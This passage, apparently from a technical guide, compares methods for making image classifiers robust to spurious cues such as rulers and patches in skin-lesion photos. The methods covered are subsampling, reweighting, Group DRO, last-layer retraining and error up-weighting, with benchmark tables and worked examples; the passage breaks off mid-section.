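*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings on each dataset, running every combination five times. One of the four datasets, CivilComments, contains online comments to be classified as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are a misleading cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy, its mean over the four datasets, and the typical time per epoch.

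| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 39 |
| Subsampling by class | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 19 |
| Reweighting by class | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 39 |
| Reweighting by group | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 33 |
| Subsampling by group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 5 |
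| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 39 |

Reweighting by group, subsampling by group and Group DRO were statistically indistinguishable on three of the four datasets, and Group DRO's higher mean comes almost entirely from MultiNLI. ERM did far better than in the earlier comparison, possibly because Idrissi and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes as well as penalties and stopping points. Subsampling by class did worse than ERM on average, probably because it can discard much of an already small group.

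Subsampling depended least on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling by group, 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for reweighting by group. Subsampling and reweighting also have one fewer setting to tune than Group DRO, which needs a step size for its group weights.

Comparing time per epoch overstates the speedup from subsampling, because subsampled epochs contain fewer images. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled model trained for about 175 epochs of 224 images, and the best Group DRO model trained for 6 epochs of 4,795, so the subsampled model processed more images in total. On CelebA, the subsampled model processed about 55 times fewer images than the Group DRO model. The amount of computation saved depends mainly on the size of the full dataset.

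Reweighting with early stopping partly resembles subsampling. If a program makes *k* random draws with replacement from a group of *N* images, the expected number of different images it sees is:

$$N\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

For the ruler dataset, one epoch of 10,000 balanced draws includes 2,500 from the benign lesions without a ruler. Those draws cover about 2,100 of the group's 7,200 images, while each malignant lesion without a ruler is drawn 12.5 times on average.

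The MultiNLI result may matter for dermoscopy. Only 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs contain the negation words, so the misleading cue helps with a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic in such a case because the lost information outweighs the benefit of removing the cue. Rulers appear in about 14% of ISIC 2019 images and correlate only weakly with malignancy, so a team with similar data should include Group DRO in its comparison, even if subsampling looks sufficient on Waterbirds and CelebA.

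### Last-layer retraining step by step

If a network's earlier layers already detect both the lesion and the ruler, changing how the final layer weights these features may be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version of this method Deep Feature Reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, or take the existing ERM model.
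2. Run held-out images through the network and store the features *z*(*x*) that enter the final layer.
3. Keep every image from the smallest held-out group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
4. Discard the old final layer and fit a new one on this balanced set by logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the resulting weights.

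With *N* images in the balanced set, step 4 solves:

$$\min_{v, b} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\left(v \cdot z(x_i) + b, \; y_i\right) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

The last term is an ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights *v*. It sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the decision. The penalty's strength, λ, is the only setting the team has to tune.

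Suppose the team held out 2,000 images from the ruler dataset in the original proportions. About 40 of these show a malignant lesion without a ruler, so the balanced set has 40 images from each group, or 160 in all. The penalty is necessary because ResNet-50 has 2,048 features at this layer, far more than the number of images. Each repetition uses 40 of the 1,440 held-out benign lesions without a ruler, but ten repetitions use about 350 different ones.

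The held-out images must be new to the network. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, plotted the features of Waterbirds images and found that the minority groups were easier to separate from the majority groups in unseen images than in training images. A network can memorize its training images, so their features are a misleading guide to what it can recognize. If the original training used every image, the team must either collect new ones or set some aside and train the ERM model again.

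Nguyen and colleagues refit the final layer with Group DRO instead of training it on balanced groups. This suits Group DRO because its convergence result covers a linear classifier on fixed features. A single layer also has less capacity than a whole network to memorize a small group.

### Whether ERM has already learned the true features

Last-layer retraining can work only if the network's features contain enough information about the lesion. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether features learned on Waterbirds contain enough information about the bird by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ERM models trained on data with different degrees of correlation between bird and background.

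| Training images that follow the link | Original backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The models recognised birds almost equally well once the misleading background was removed, even when the background had always matched the type of bird in their training data. All of them started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, which may have supplied many of the bird features. But results were similar for models trained without pretraining on artificial images, each of which paired an easy picture with a harder one. The harder picture was difficult to recover from the features only when the two pictures were perfectly correlated and one was far harder than the other.

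On the standard benchmarks, refitting the final layer roughly matched Group DRO on three of the four datasets, as these worst-group accuracies show:

| Dataset | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Fitting the new layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images, once the program has stored their features.

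Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important information before the final layer. They selected features from every layer and fitted the new classifier to those, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A team could try this if an early layer still distinguishes lesion features that the last layer does not.

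### The test on skin lesions

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on images from the ISIC archive. Coloured patches appeared beside 46% of the benign lesions in the training set and none of the malignant ones, so a patch predicted a benign diagnosis. The researchers created the missing group by adding patches to malignant images, 60 for retraining the last layer and 479 for testing.

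| Group | ERM | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without a patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign with a patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant without a patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant with a patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy improved from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under ERM. After retraining, accuracy is lowest on benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%.

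The gain may also have little to do with patches. The ERM model was about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch. Only 12% of its training images were malignant, so refitting on equal numbers of malignant and benign images would raise accuracy on malignant lesions and lower it on benign ones even without an artifact. The retrained model was more accurate with a patch than without one in both classes. It may have learned to distinguish the patches the researchers added to malignant images from the real ones on benign images.

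Heatmaps of individual neurons gave more direct evidence that some reliance on the patch remained. Some neurons responded mainly to patches, and retraining gave these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and retraining kept some of these. The final layer can't separate the two signals within such a neuron. It can only change the neuron's total influence or try to cancel the unwanted part with other neurons. The researchers caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate, but their results are a good reason to test a retrained dermoscopy model directly on images with added artifacts.

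### How balanced the held-out images need to be

Last-layer retraining can help even when the groups are not perfectly equal. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) started with a balanced set and replaced part of the worst group with other images from the same class, keeping the total size constant. With a quarter of the worst-group images, the method achieved 67% of the full improvement over ERM, averaged over four datasets. On CelebA, this meant using 23 blond men instead of 92.

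They also refitted the final layer on class-balanced sets without group labels. This reached 94% of the worst-group accuracy of the fully balanced version on average, but results varied widely. It matched the fully balanced version on Waterbirds (92.6% against 92.4%) but fell well short on CelebA (73.7% against 87.0%). Holding out 5% of the data for this step could raise worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points, which they called a "free lunch".

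Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) revise that conclusion in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, both in the data used to train the whole network and in the held-out data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining improved significantly on ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced. They attribute much of the "free lunch" to weak ERM baselines on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from a validation set where each kind of bird already appeared equally often on land and water.

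In the ruler dataset, balancing only the classes would leave the odds ratio between ruler and malignancy at 81, so the association that led the old layer to use the ruler would be just as strong when training the new one.

LaBonte and colleagues' other method, selective last-layer finetuning, aims to select more useful images without artifact labels. It chooses the held-out images on which the final ERM model's outputs differ most from those of a version saved earlier in training. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 83.9%, using class labels for less than 3% of the held-out images. Choosing settings still required some group labels.

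Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always the best target. The balancing method also matters. When they trained whole networks on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply during training with both forms of reweighting, but not with subsampling. Subsampling was also the best way to balance the held-out set for last-layer retraining on CelebA.

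### Choosing a method

A team that already has an ERM model can start with last-layer retraining, because a first attempt takes minutes and requires artifact labels for only a few hundred images. The method can fail when groups are very small, such as eight images each. If the refitted model still responds to rulers, its features probably mix the ruler with the lesion, and the team should retrain the whole network.

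| Situation | Method to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact labels only for held-out images | Last-layer retraining | It needs no artifact labels for the training images |
| All training images labelled, at least a few hundred in the smallest group | Subsampling | It trains quickly and depends little on regularization |
| All training images labelled, but subsampling would lose rare kinds of lesion | Reweighting with early stopping or a strong penalty | It can draw on every image |
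| Groups differ in difficulty, or the artifact affects a small part of the data | Group DRO with strong regularization | Its weights adapt to the losses |

Subsampling is the method most in doubt for the ruler dataset, because discarding 7,000 benign lesions could remove most examples of an uncommon kind of mole. A subsampled model did reach 89.1% on Waterbirds, whose smallest group has only 56 images, but its network had already learned from ordinary photographs, which show birds far more often than skin lesions. The team can test subsampling with little compute by training on several random subsamples. If accuracy on benign lesions without a ruler varies widely between them, 200 images are too few to represent that group, and reweighting or Group DRO is the better choice.

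Wrong artifact labels affect all of these methods, but some errors do less harm than others. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) used a program that flagged about twice as many minority images in Waterbirds as there were. Rebalancing with these labels still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the large groups fell by one to two points. This was a single training run on one dataset, but it suggests that when a ruler detector is uncertain, missing a true minority image may do more harm than including a false one.

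## Up-weighting misclassified images when the artifact is not labelled

Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling need an artifact label for every training image. A team without those labels can use a model's mistakes as a substitute. If a model relies on rulers, the training images it misclassifies should mostly be those where the ruler is misleading. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) introduced a training method based on this idea, and many later methods are variations on it.

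### The two training runs

Just Train Twice has four steps:

1. Train a first model with ERM for *T* epochs, then stop.
2. Run every training image through this model and collect the ones it misclassifies. These images are the error set, *E*.
3. Build a new training set that repeats each image in the error set λ<sub>up</sub> times and includes every other image once.
4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM, and discard the first model.

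The second model therefore minimizes this weighted loss over the *n* original training images:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if image } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the up-weighting factor λ<sub>up</sub> is 1, this is ordinary ERM.

Training of the first model has to stop early, because a network that fits every training image has an empty error set, but it can also stop too early. If the model classifies every lesion in the ruler dataset as benign after a few updates, its error set is all 2,000 malignant lesions, with and without rulers. Up-weighting them changes the class balance but leaves the odds ratio between ruler and malignancy at 81.

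Liu and colleagues stopped training the first model after 60 epochs on Waterbirds (about 4,500 updates) and after one epoch on CelebA (about 1,300 updates). Both models also had a strong ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty. On Waterbirds, the second model's worst-group accuracy was high when the first had trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and lower when the first had trained for much less or much more time.

The error set also works best when it stays fixed. In one test on Waterbirds, the researchers updated it during the second run, replacing it with the second model's current errors. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs and 77.1% when they updated it every 10.

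### The error set on the ruler dataset

Suppose the first model follows the ruler completely. It misclassifies the 800 benign lesions with a ruler and the 200 malignant lesions without one, so the error set is exactly the two minority groups. Up-weighting them divides the odds ratio between ruler and malignancy by the square of the factor:

$$\frac{1800 \,/\, 800\lambda_{\text{up}}}{200\lambda_{\text{up}} \,/\, 7200} = \frac{81}{\lambda_{\text{up}}^2}$$

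A factor of 9 brings the ratio down to 1, as it did for the two merged sets of labelled images, but without anyone having to label the rulers. A factor of 20 is too high because it lowers the ratio to 0.2, which makes the ruler a sign that a lesion is benign.

A real error set also contains images that the model gets wrong for other reasons. If 300 such images join the 1,000 from the minority groups, the minority share of the error set falls from 100% to 77%. The consequences depend on what the 300 images are. They might be hard cases, such as early melanomas that look like moles although a ruler is present, or benign lesions without a ruler that someone recorded as malignant. The table shows the effective number of images in each group, based on recorded diagnoses, when the error set is up-weighted by a factor of 9.

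| Recorded group | Original images | Minority groups only | With 300 hard melanomas | With 300 wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without a ruler | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 6,900 |
| Benign with a ruler | 800 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Malignant without a ruler | 200 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 4,500 |
| Malignant with a ruler | 1,800 | 1,800 | 4,200 | 1,800 |
| **Odds ratio** | **81** | **1** | **2.3** | **0.4** |

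The hard melanomas restore part of the link between ruler and malignancy, because they belong to a group in which that link holds. The wrong diagnoses do more damage, because 2,700 of the 4,500 effective images recorded as malignant without a ruler show benign lesions.

Among the benign lesions without a ruler, 4% are mislabelled as malignant. Up-weighting the mislabelled lesions by a factor of 9 gives them 28% of the total weight of these benign lesions, and with a factor above 23 they outweigh the correctly labelled ones. If the mislabelled lesions look like other moles, the second model then does best by classifying ordinary moles without a ruler as malignant.

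### The original results

Just Train Twice made up about three quarters of the difference in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO, averaged over four datasets:

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.6 points lower than with ERM. The method used no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used them on the validation images to choose the settings, including *T* and the up-weighting factor. They note that balancing the classes does about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments.

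The researchers then used the training images' group labels to see what the error sets contained. The next table covers the group where ERM had done worst.

| Dataset | Share of training data | Share of error set | Share of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

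The error set included most of the worst group, but most of the errors came from other groups. On Waterbirds, the two minority groups together made up about 46% of the error set. Another 53% were waterbirds on water, which follow the usual link between bird and background but belong to the rarer class. On CelebA, about three quarters of the errors were blond women, who also follow the usual link and belong to the rarer class. Much of the method's effect on CelebA may therefore come from giving more weight to all blond people.

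These extra images were useful on Waterbirds, where removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping every image in the error set for another from the same group instead lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images.

The mix also helps explain why the researchers chose an up-weighting factor of 100 for Waterbirds. The odds ratio between water and waterbirds is about 360 in the original data. If the error set had contained all of both minority groups and nothing else, a factor of 19 would have removed the link. With the actual error set, a factor of 100 lowers the ratio to between 1 and 2.

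### Skin lesions that are hard for other reasons

Up-weighting misclassified images assumes that the shortcut causes many of the errors. This holds for Waterbirds, where recognising the bird is fairly easy, but it may not hold for skin lesions, which are difficult to diagnose even without a misleading artifact. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on ISIC images with coloured patches. The training set had about 5,000 images in each of three groups, but only 100 images of malignant lesions with a patch, and those patches were added digitally.

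Malignant lesions with a patch were 0.7% of the training images and only 1.05% to 2.75% of the images selected for up-weighting from the ERM model's errors. This group was at most about four times as common among the selected images as in the training data, compared with 16 times for the worst group in Waterbirds.

| Method | Malignant with a patch | Worst group | Mean of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
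| ERM | 55.6% | 55.6% | 80.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 55.0% | 55.0% | 79.0% |
| Reweighting by group | 59.3% | 59.3% | 79.3% |
| Group DRO | 76.3% | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO with group-size adjustment | 80.3% | 78.6% | 86.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 86.5% | 75.8% | 87.1% |

Just Train Twice did no better than ERM, while three methods that used group labels gained at least 20 points in the worst group. The patches were artificial, and results for the smallest group varied by several points between runs, but this variation is too small to explain a 20-point difference. Just Train Twice also did poorly on a second dataset, where the mix of diagnoses differed by skin tone.

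Difficult images affected Group DRO too. It gave the most weight to the two groups without patches, because the loss on the 100 malignant images with a patch fell quickly in training. Adding the group-size adjustment moved the weight to the small group and raised that group's accuracy by four points. A team can make this correction only if it knows which images belong to the group.

### Wrong diagnoses in the error set

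Mislabelled images are a greater danger than hard ones, because a good model will misclassify nearly all of them. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, flipped some of the training labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

| Labels flipped | ERM | Just Train Twice | Selection by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
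| None | 68.7% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 6.0% | 83.2% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 2.7% | 81.8% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, the average accuracy of Just Train Twice was only 10.7%, far worse than guessing. The up-weighting factor can account for this. If a share η of the labels is wrong and the first model is right about every image, the error set consists entirely of mislabelled images. These outweigh the correctly labelled ones when:

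$$\lambda_{\text{up}} > \frac{1 - \eta}{\eta}$$

The threshold factor is 9 when 10% of the labels are flipped and 2.3 when 30% are. With a factor well above the threshold, the second model learns the opposite of the correct answers. A small enough factor would have avoided the collapse, since a factor of 1 is the same as ERM.

Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by selecting images the first model is unsure about, whether or not its answer matches the label. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for class probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>* is:

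$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a model gives a 3% chance of malignancy to a benign mole mislabelled as malignant. The loss is 3.5 and the entropy is 0.13. The model might give a 40% chance to a real melanoma photographed without a ruler, because the lesion's appearance raises the estimate and the missing ruler lowers it. The loss is then 0.9 and the entropy is 0.67. The mislabelled mole therefore ranks above the melanoma by loss but below it by entropy.

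This fails if the shortcut makes the model so confident that it assigns the melanoma a 3% probability as well. Oh and colleagues therefore train the first model with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, penalize overconfident outputs, and average the predictions of several saved versions. When 30% of the labels were flipped, up to 30% of the images they selected came from the minority groups, which make up 5% of the data.

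### Later ways to infer the groups

Most later methods refit only the final layer, so they avoid a second full training run. They differ mainly in how they choose or weight the held-out images:

- **Probability.** Automatic feature reweighting gives an image more weight when the ERM model gives its correct class a low probability.
- **Disagreement.** Selective last-layer finetuning, the method from LaBonte and colleagues, picks images on which the final model and an earlier version differ most.
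- **High and low loss.** EVaLS, from Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, takes equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images in each class.
- **Errors and uncertainty.** Evidential Alignment, from Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, weights misclassified images by how uncertain the model is about them.

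EVaLS uses high-loss images as stand-ins for the minority groups and low-loss images for the large groups. Among 2,000 held-out images from the ruler dataset, about 400 are malignant, and 40 of those have no ruler. Ideally, those 40 have the highest loss of the malignant images, and the 40 with the lowest loss all have a ruler. The theory behind EVaLS shows that this balance between the groups is possible only if the model's scores in the two groups are distributed in certain ways. Ghaznavi and colleagues also warn that a small dataset may supply too few images.

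Evidential Alignment replaces the usual class probabilities with an amount of evidence for each class, *e<sub>k</sub>*, which is never negative. With *K* classes, the uncertainty of an image is:

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1)}$$

A correctly classified image has a weight of 1, and a misclassified one has a weight of *u*, the model's uncertainty. With two classes, *u* is 0.1 when total evidence is 18 and 0.67 when it is 1. Because *u* never exceeds 1, no error counts more than a correct answer, although the paper describes this as up-weighting misclassified images. The formula reduces the influence of confident errors. That limits the harm from images labelled with the wrong diagnosis, but it also discounts any melanoma that the model confidently calls benign because the image has no ruler.

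The table compares the worst-group accuracies that these papers report. The third column shows whether the method used group labels to choose its settings.

| Method | Retrains | Group labels for settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Whole network | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Last layer | Yes | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| Selective last-layer finetuning | Last layer | Yes | 91.6% | 83.9% |
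| EVaLS | Last layer | No | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| Evidential Alignment | Last layer | No | 92.2% | 84.4% |

The Waterbirds results are weak evidence of how well a method infers groups, because selective finetuning, EVaLS and Evidential Alignment all refit the last layer on validation images whose backgrounds are already balanced within each class. CelebA is a better test. Balancing the classes alone reached only 73.7% there in the earlier experiments on last-layer retraining. The newer methods score about 10 points higher, which suggests that they do find useful images.

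Ye and colleagues also tested CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, with groups based on diagnosis, race and sex. Worst-group accuracy was 22.0% with ERM, 60.4% with Just Train Twice, 72.7% with group-balanced last-layer retraining and 73.6% with Evidential Alignment. Average accuracy fell from 90.8% with ERM to 79.9% with Evidential Alignment. The worst-group results are encouraging for medical images, but the groups don't involve an artifact, and Evidential Alignment's lead over last-layer retraining is within the variation between runs.

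Two other methods use a small set of images with group labels to judge the rest. In their 2026 paper on label noise, Jo and colleagues compare each training image with minority-group validation images of the same recorded class. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of images to another based on their features. If *f<sub>i</sub>* is a score that rises as image *i* becomes a poorer match, its weight is:

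$$w_i \propto \exp(-f_i / \tau)$$

The setting τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A landbird on land with a "waterbird" label looks unlike real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, this method's worst-group accuracy was 85.3%. Accuracy on the same measure fell from 88.3% to 52.9% for automatic feature reweighting and from 90.6% to 52.2% for Group DRO, even though Group DRO had the group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports only a slight drop in worst-group accuracy with up to 40% of the held-out class labels wrong. Both methods depend on the small reference set having correct labels.

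### Using errors when the artifact is known

When anyone can see the artifact at a glance, labelling it is usually better than up-weighting misclassified images. The results on skin lesions show how much accuracy a team could lose by up-weighting instead. Up-weighting becomes more attractive when labelling the artifact requires a specialist, as it may for chest drains, or when the collection is very large and no artifact detector works well across its sources. The diagnoses should be reliable, and the team still needs artifact labels for its validation and test images.

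Another reason to up-weight misclassified images is that the dataset may contain other artifacts nobody has labelled. A model's errors can reflect every shortcut it uses, including those the group labels leave out. Ghaznavi and colleagues compared methods on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two shortcuts, when only one shortcut was labelled. Worst-group accuracy was 73.1% with Group DRO and 79.6% with last-layer retraining. Just Train Twice reached 79.5% and EVaLS 82.1% without using group labels in training.

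A team can test the approach with little effort by checking about 100 random images from the error set for the artifact. In the ruler dataset, the minority groups make up 10% of the training images. If they also make up about 10% of the errors, up-weighting the errors won't weaken the link between ruler and diagnosis. If their share is closer to 77%, as in the diluted example, the method has a reasonable chance of working.

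The team could also label the whole error set. Checking 1,300 images for rulers takes less than two hours, and a dermatologist can review any doubtful diagnoses at the same time. The team can then correct the wrong labels and up-weight only the images in the minority groups.

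## Groups with few images or none

Group DRO, group reweighting and last-layer retraining all need images from every group. The ruler dataset meets this requirement, with 200 images in its smallest group. Some real collections have only a few images in one group, and others have none.

### Skin patches and chest drains

In the ISIC archive, coloured patches appear beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Model Patching*, divided the images as follows:

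| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without a patch | 8,062 | 1,034 | 1,026 |
| Benign with a patch | 7,420 | 936 | 895 |
| Malignant without a patch | 1,843 | 204 | 239 |
| Malignant with a patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most studies of these images therefore use three groups, with all malignant lesions in one. Kumar et al. and Le et al. had a fourth group only because they pasted patches onto malignant images.

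Chest X-rays have a similar gap for a different reason. The published drain labels cover only X-rays with a collapsed lung, so a team that relies on them has no images labelled as having a drain but no collapsed lung. Such X-rays exist, and a detector like the one Sourget and colleagues trained can find them. If a program treats every missing label as "no drain", it will put these images in the wrong group. A team should check whether a group is really empty before looking for ways to fill it.

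The two gaps also have different consequences. A classifier that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion could miss a melanoma that has a patch beside it, and no ISIC image would reveal the error. With chest drains, the dangerous error is missing a collapsed lung that has no drain, and the published labels cover that group. The unlabelled group matters mainly for false alarms.

### What a missing group makes impossible

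A team can't give weight to a group with no images. The reweighting formula divides by the number of images in the group, and Group DRO's group-size adjustment divides by the square root of that number. Group DRO also needs a loss for each group, and if a program records zero for an empty group, that group's weight shrinks towards zero during training.

Reweighting the three ISIC groups doesn't help, because the share of malignant lesions among images with a patch stays at zero whatever weights the team chooses. The model can lower its loss by classifying every lesion with a patch as benign, and the training set contains no counterexample.

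Accuracy on the missing group is also unknown, so worst-group accuracy on the remaining groups can be misleading. Suppose the ruler dataset had no malignant lesions without a ruler. The table compares the lesion rule, which is right 85% of the time, with a "combined rule" that calls every lesion without a ruler benign and uses the lesion rule for the rest.

| Group | Images | Lesion rule | Combined rule |
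|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without a ruler | 7,200 | 85% | 100% |
| Benign with a ruler | 800 | 85% | 85% |
| Malignant with a ruler | 1,800 | 85% | 85% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **85%** | **96%** |
| **Worst of the three groups** | | **85%** | **85%** |
| Malignant without a ruler | 0 | 85% | 0% |

The combined rule misses every cancer photographed without a ruler, but it matches the lesion rule in the worst observed group and beats it by 11 points on average. Group DRO over three groups therefore gives the lesion rule no advantage, and ERM favors the combined rule. For training to favor the lesion rule, it needs images from the missing group or an assumption about how the artifact should affect the model.

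### Results on ISIC with three groups

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, build such an assumption into training. Each image comes with a mask *m* that marks the pixels covered by the patch, and the model should give the same answer whatever those pixels contain. One of their methods searches for the change ε to the marked pixels that raises the loss most, and trains on the changed image as well as the original:

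$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \left[ \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \alpha \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell(x_i + \epsilon \odot m_i, \, y_i; \theta) \right]$$

The symbol ⊙ restricts the change to pixels where the mask is non-zero. The setting κ limits the change to any pixel, and α weights the second term. Another method penalizes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the marked pixels. Heo and colleagues trained a small network without pretraining and averaged three runs.

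| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 72.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 64.4% |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 67.5% |

The last column averages the lowest accuracy in each run, so it can be lower than any other figure in its row.

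Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by less than three points, while its accuracy on benign lesions with a patch fell by 33 points. Its worst-group accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The combined method did better, but it also had masks showing where the patch was, which can't be learned from a group label that only marks a patch as present.

High accuracy on benign lesions with a patch doesn't prove that a model relies on the patch. Heo and colleagues note that these images are consistently at a different scale, which may make them easier to classify. In a separate test to compare some of the methods more closely, they replaced the patches with the average colour of the image. Accuracy on these lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the model trained on worst-case changes, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for a model that combined the gradient penalty with a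 guaranteed limit on the effect of any allowed change.

Both models apparently still used the patch as evidence of a benign lesion, although the filled-in area might also have distorted their predictions. The masks on malignant images are empty because those images have no patches, so no training image has a changed patch beside a malignant lesion.

### Eight images in each minority group

A group with a few images can have a weight and a loss, but it may be too small to represent the lesions it stands for. Delzer and Bender tested this situation on five datasets:

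| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Tell dark squares from bright ones | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Recognise smiling in CelebA portraits | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Recognise blond hair in CelebA portraits | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Find breast cancer in tissue images | Colour tint from each hospital |
| Follicles | Tell early from growing ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle |

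Each of the first four datasets has two versions, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, the feature matches the class in 98% of the images, so the four groups have 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. In the asymmetric version, the feature appears in half of one class and 2% of the other, so the groups have 250, 250, 490 and 10 images. The asymmetric version resembles the ISIC patches, except that its rarest group has 10 images rather than none.

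Of the 1,000 images, 800 were for training and 200 for validation, so each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 1,507 images in total and 93 training images in the smallest group. The other datasets had much larger test sets. Smiling, for example, had 4,850 test images per group.

For each version, the researchers trained one ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with ERM, starting from random parameters. They then applied five correction methods to that model.

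Last-layer retraining used eight images from each group, 32 in all, or 372 for Follicles. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out images, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. They acknowledge that this probably made last-layer retraining less effective. Group DRO updated the whole network on all the training images, usually with an ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty of 0.1.

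Two methods start by finding a direction *v* in the network's features that corresponds to the artifact. One way to estimate it uses the features *a* and artifact labels *q* (0 or 1) of images from a single class:

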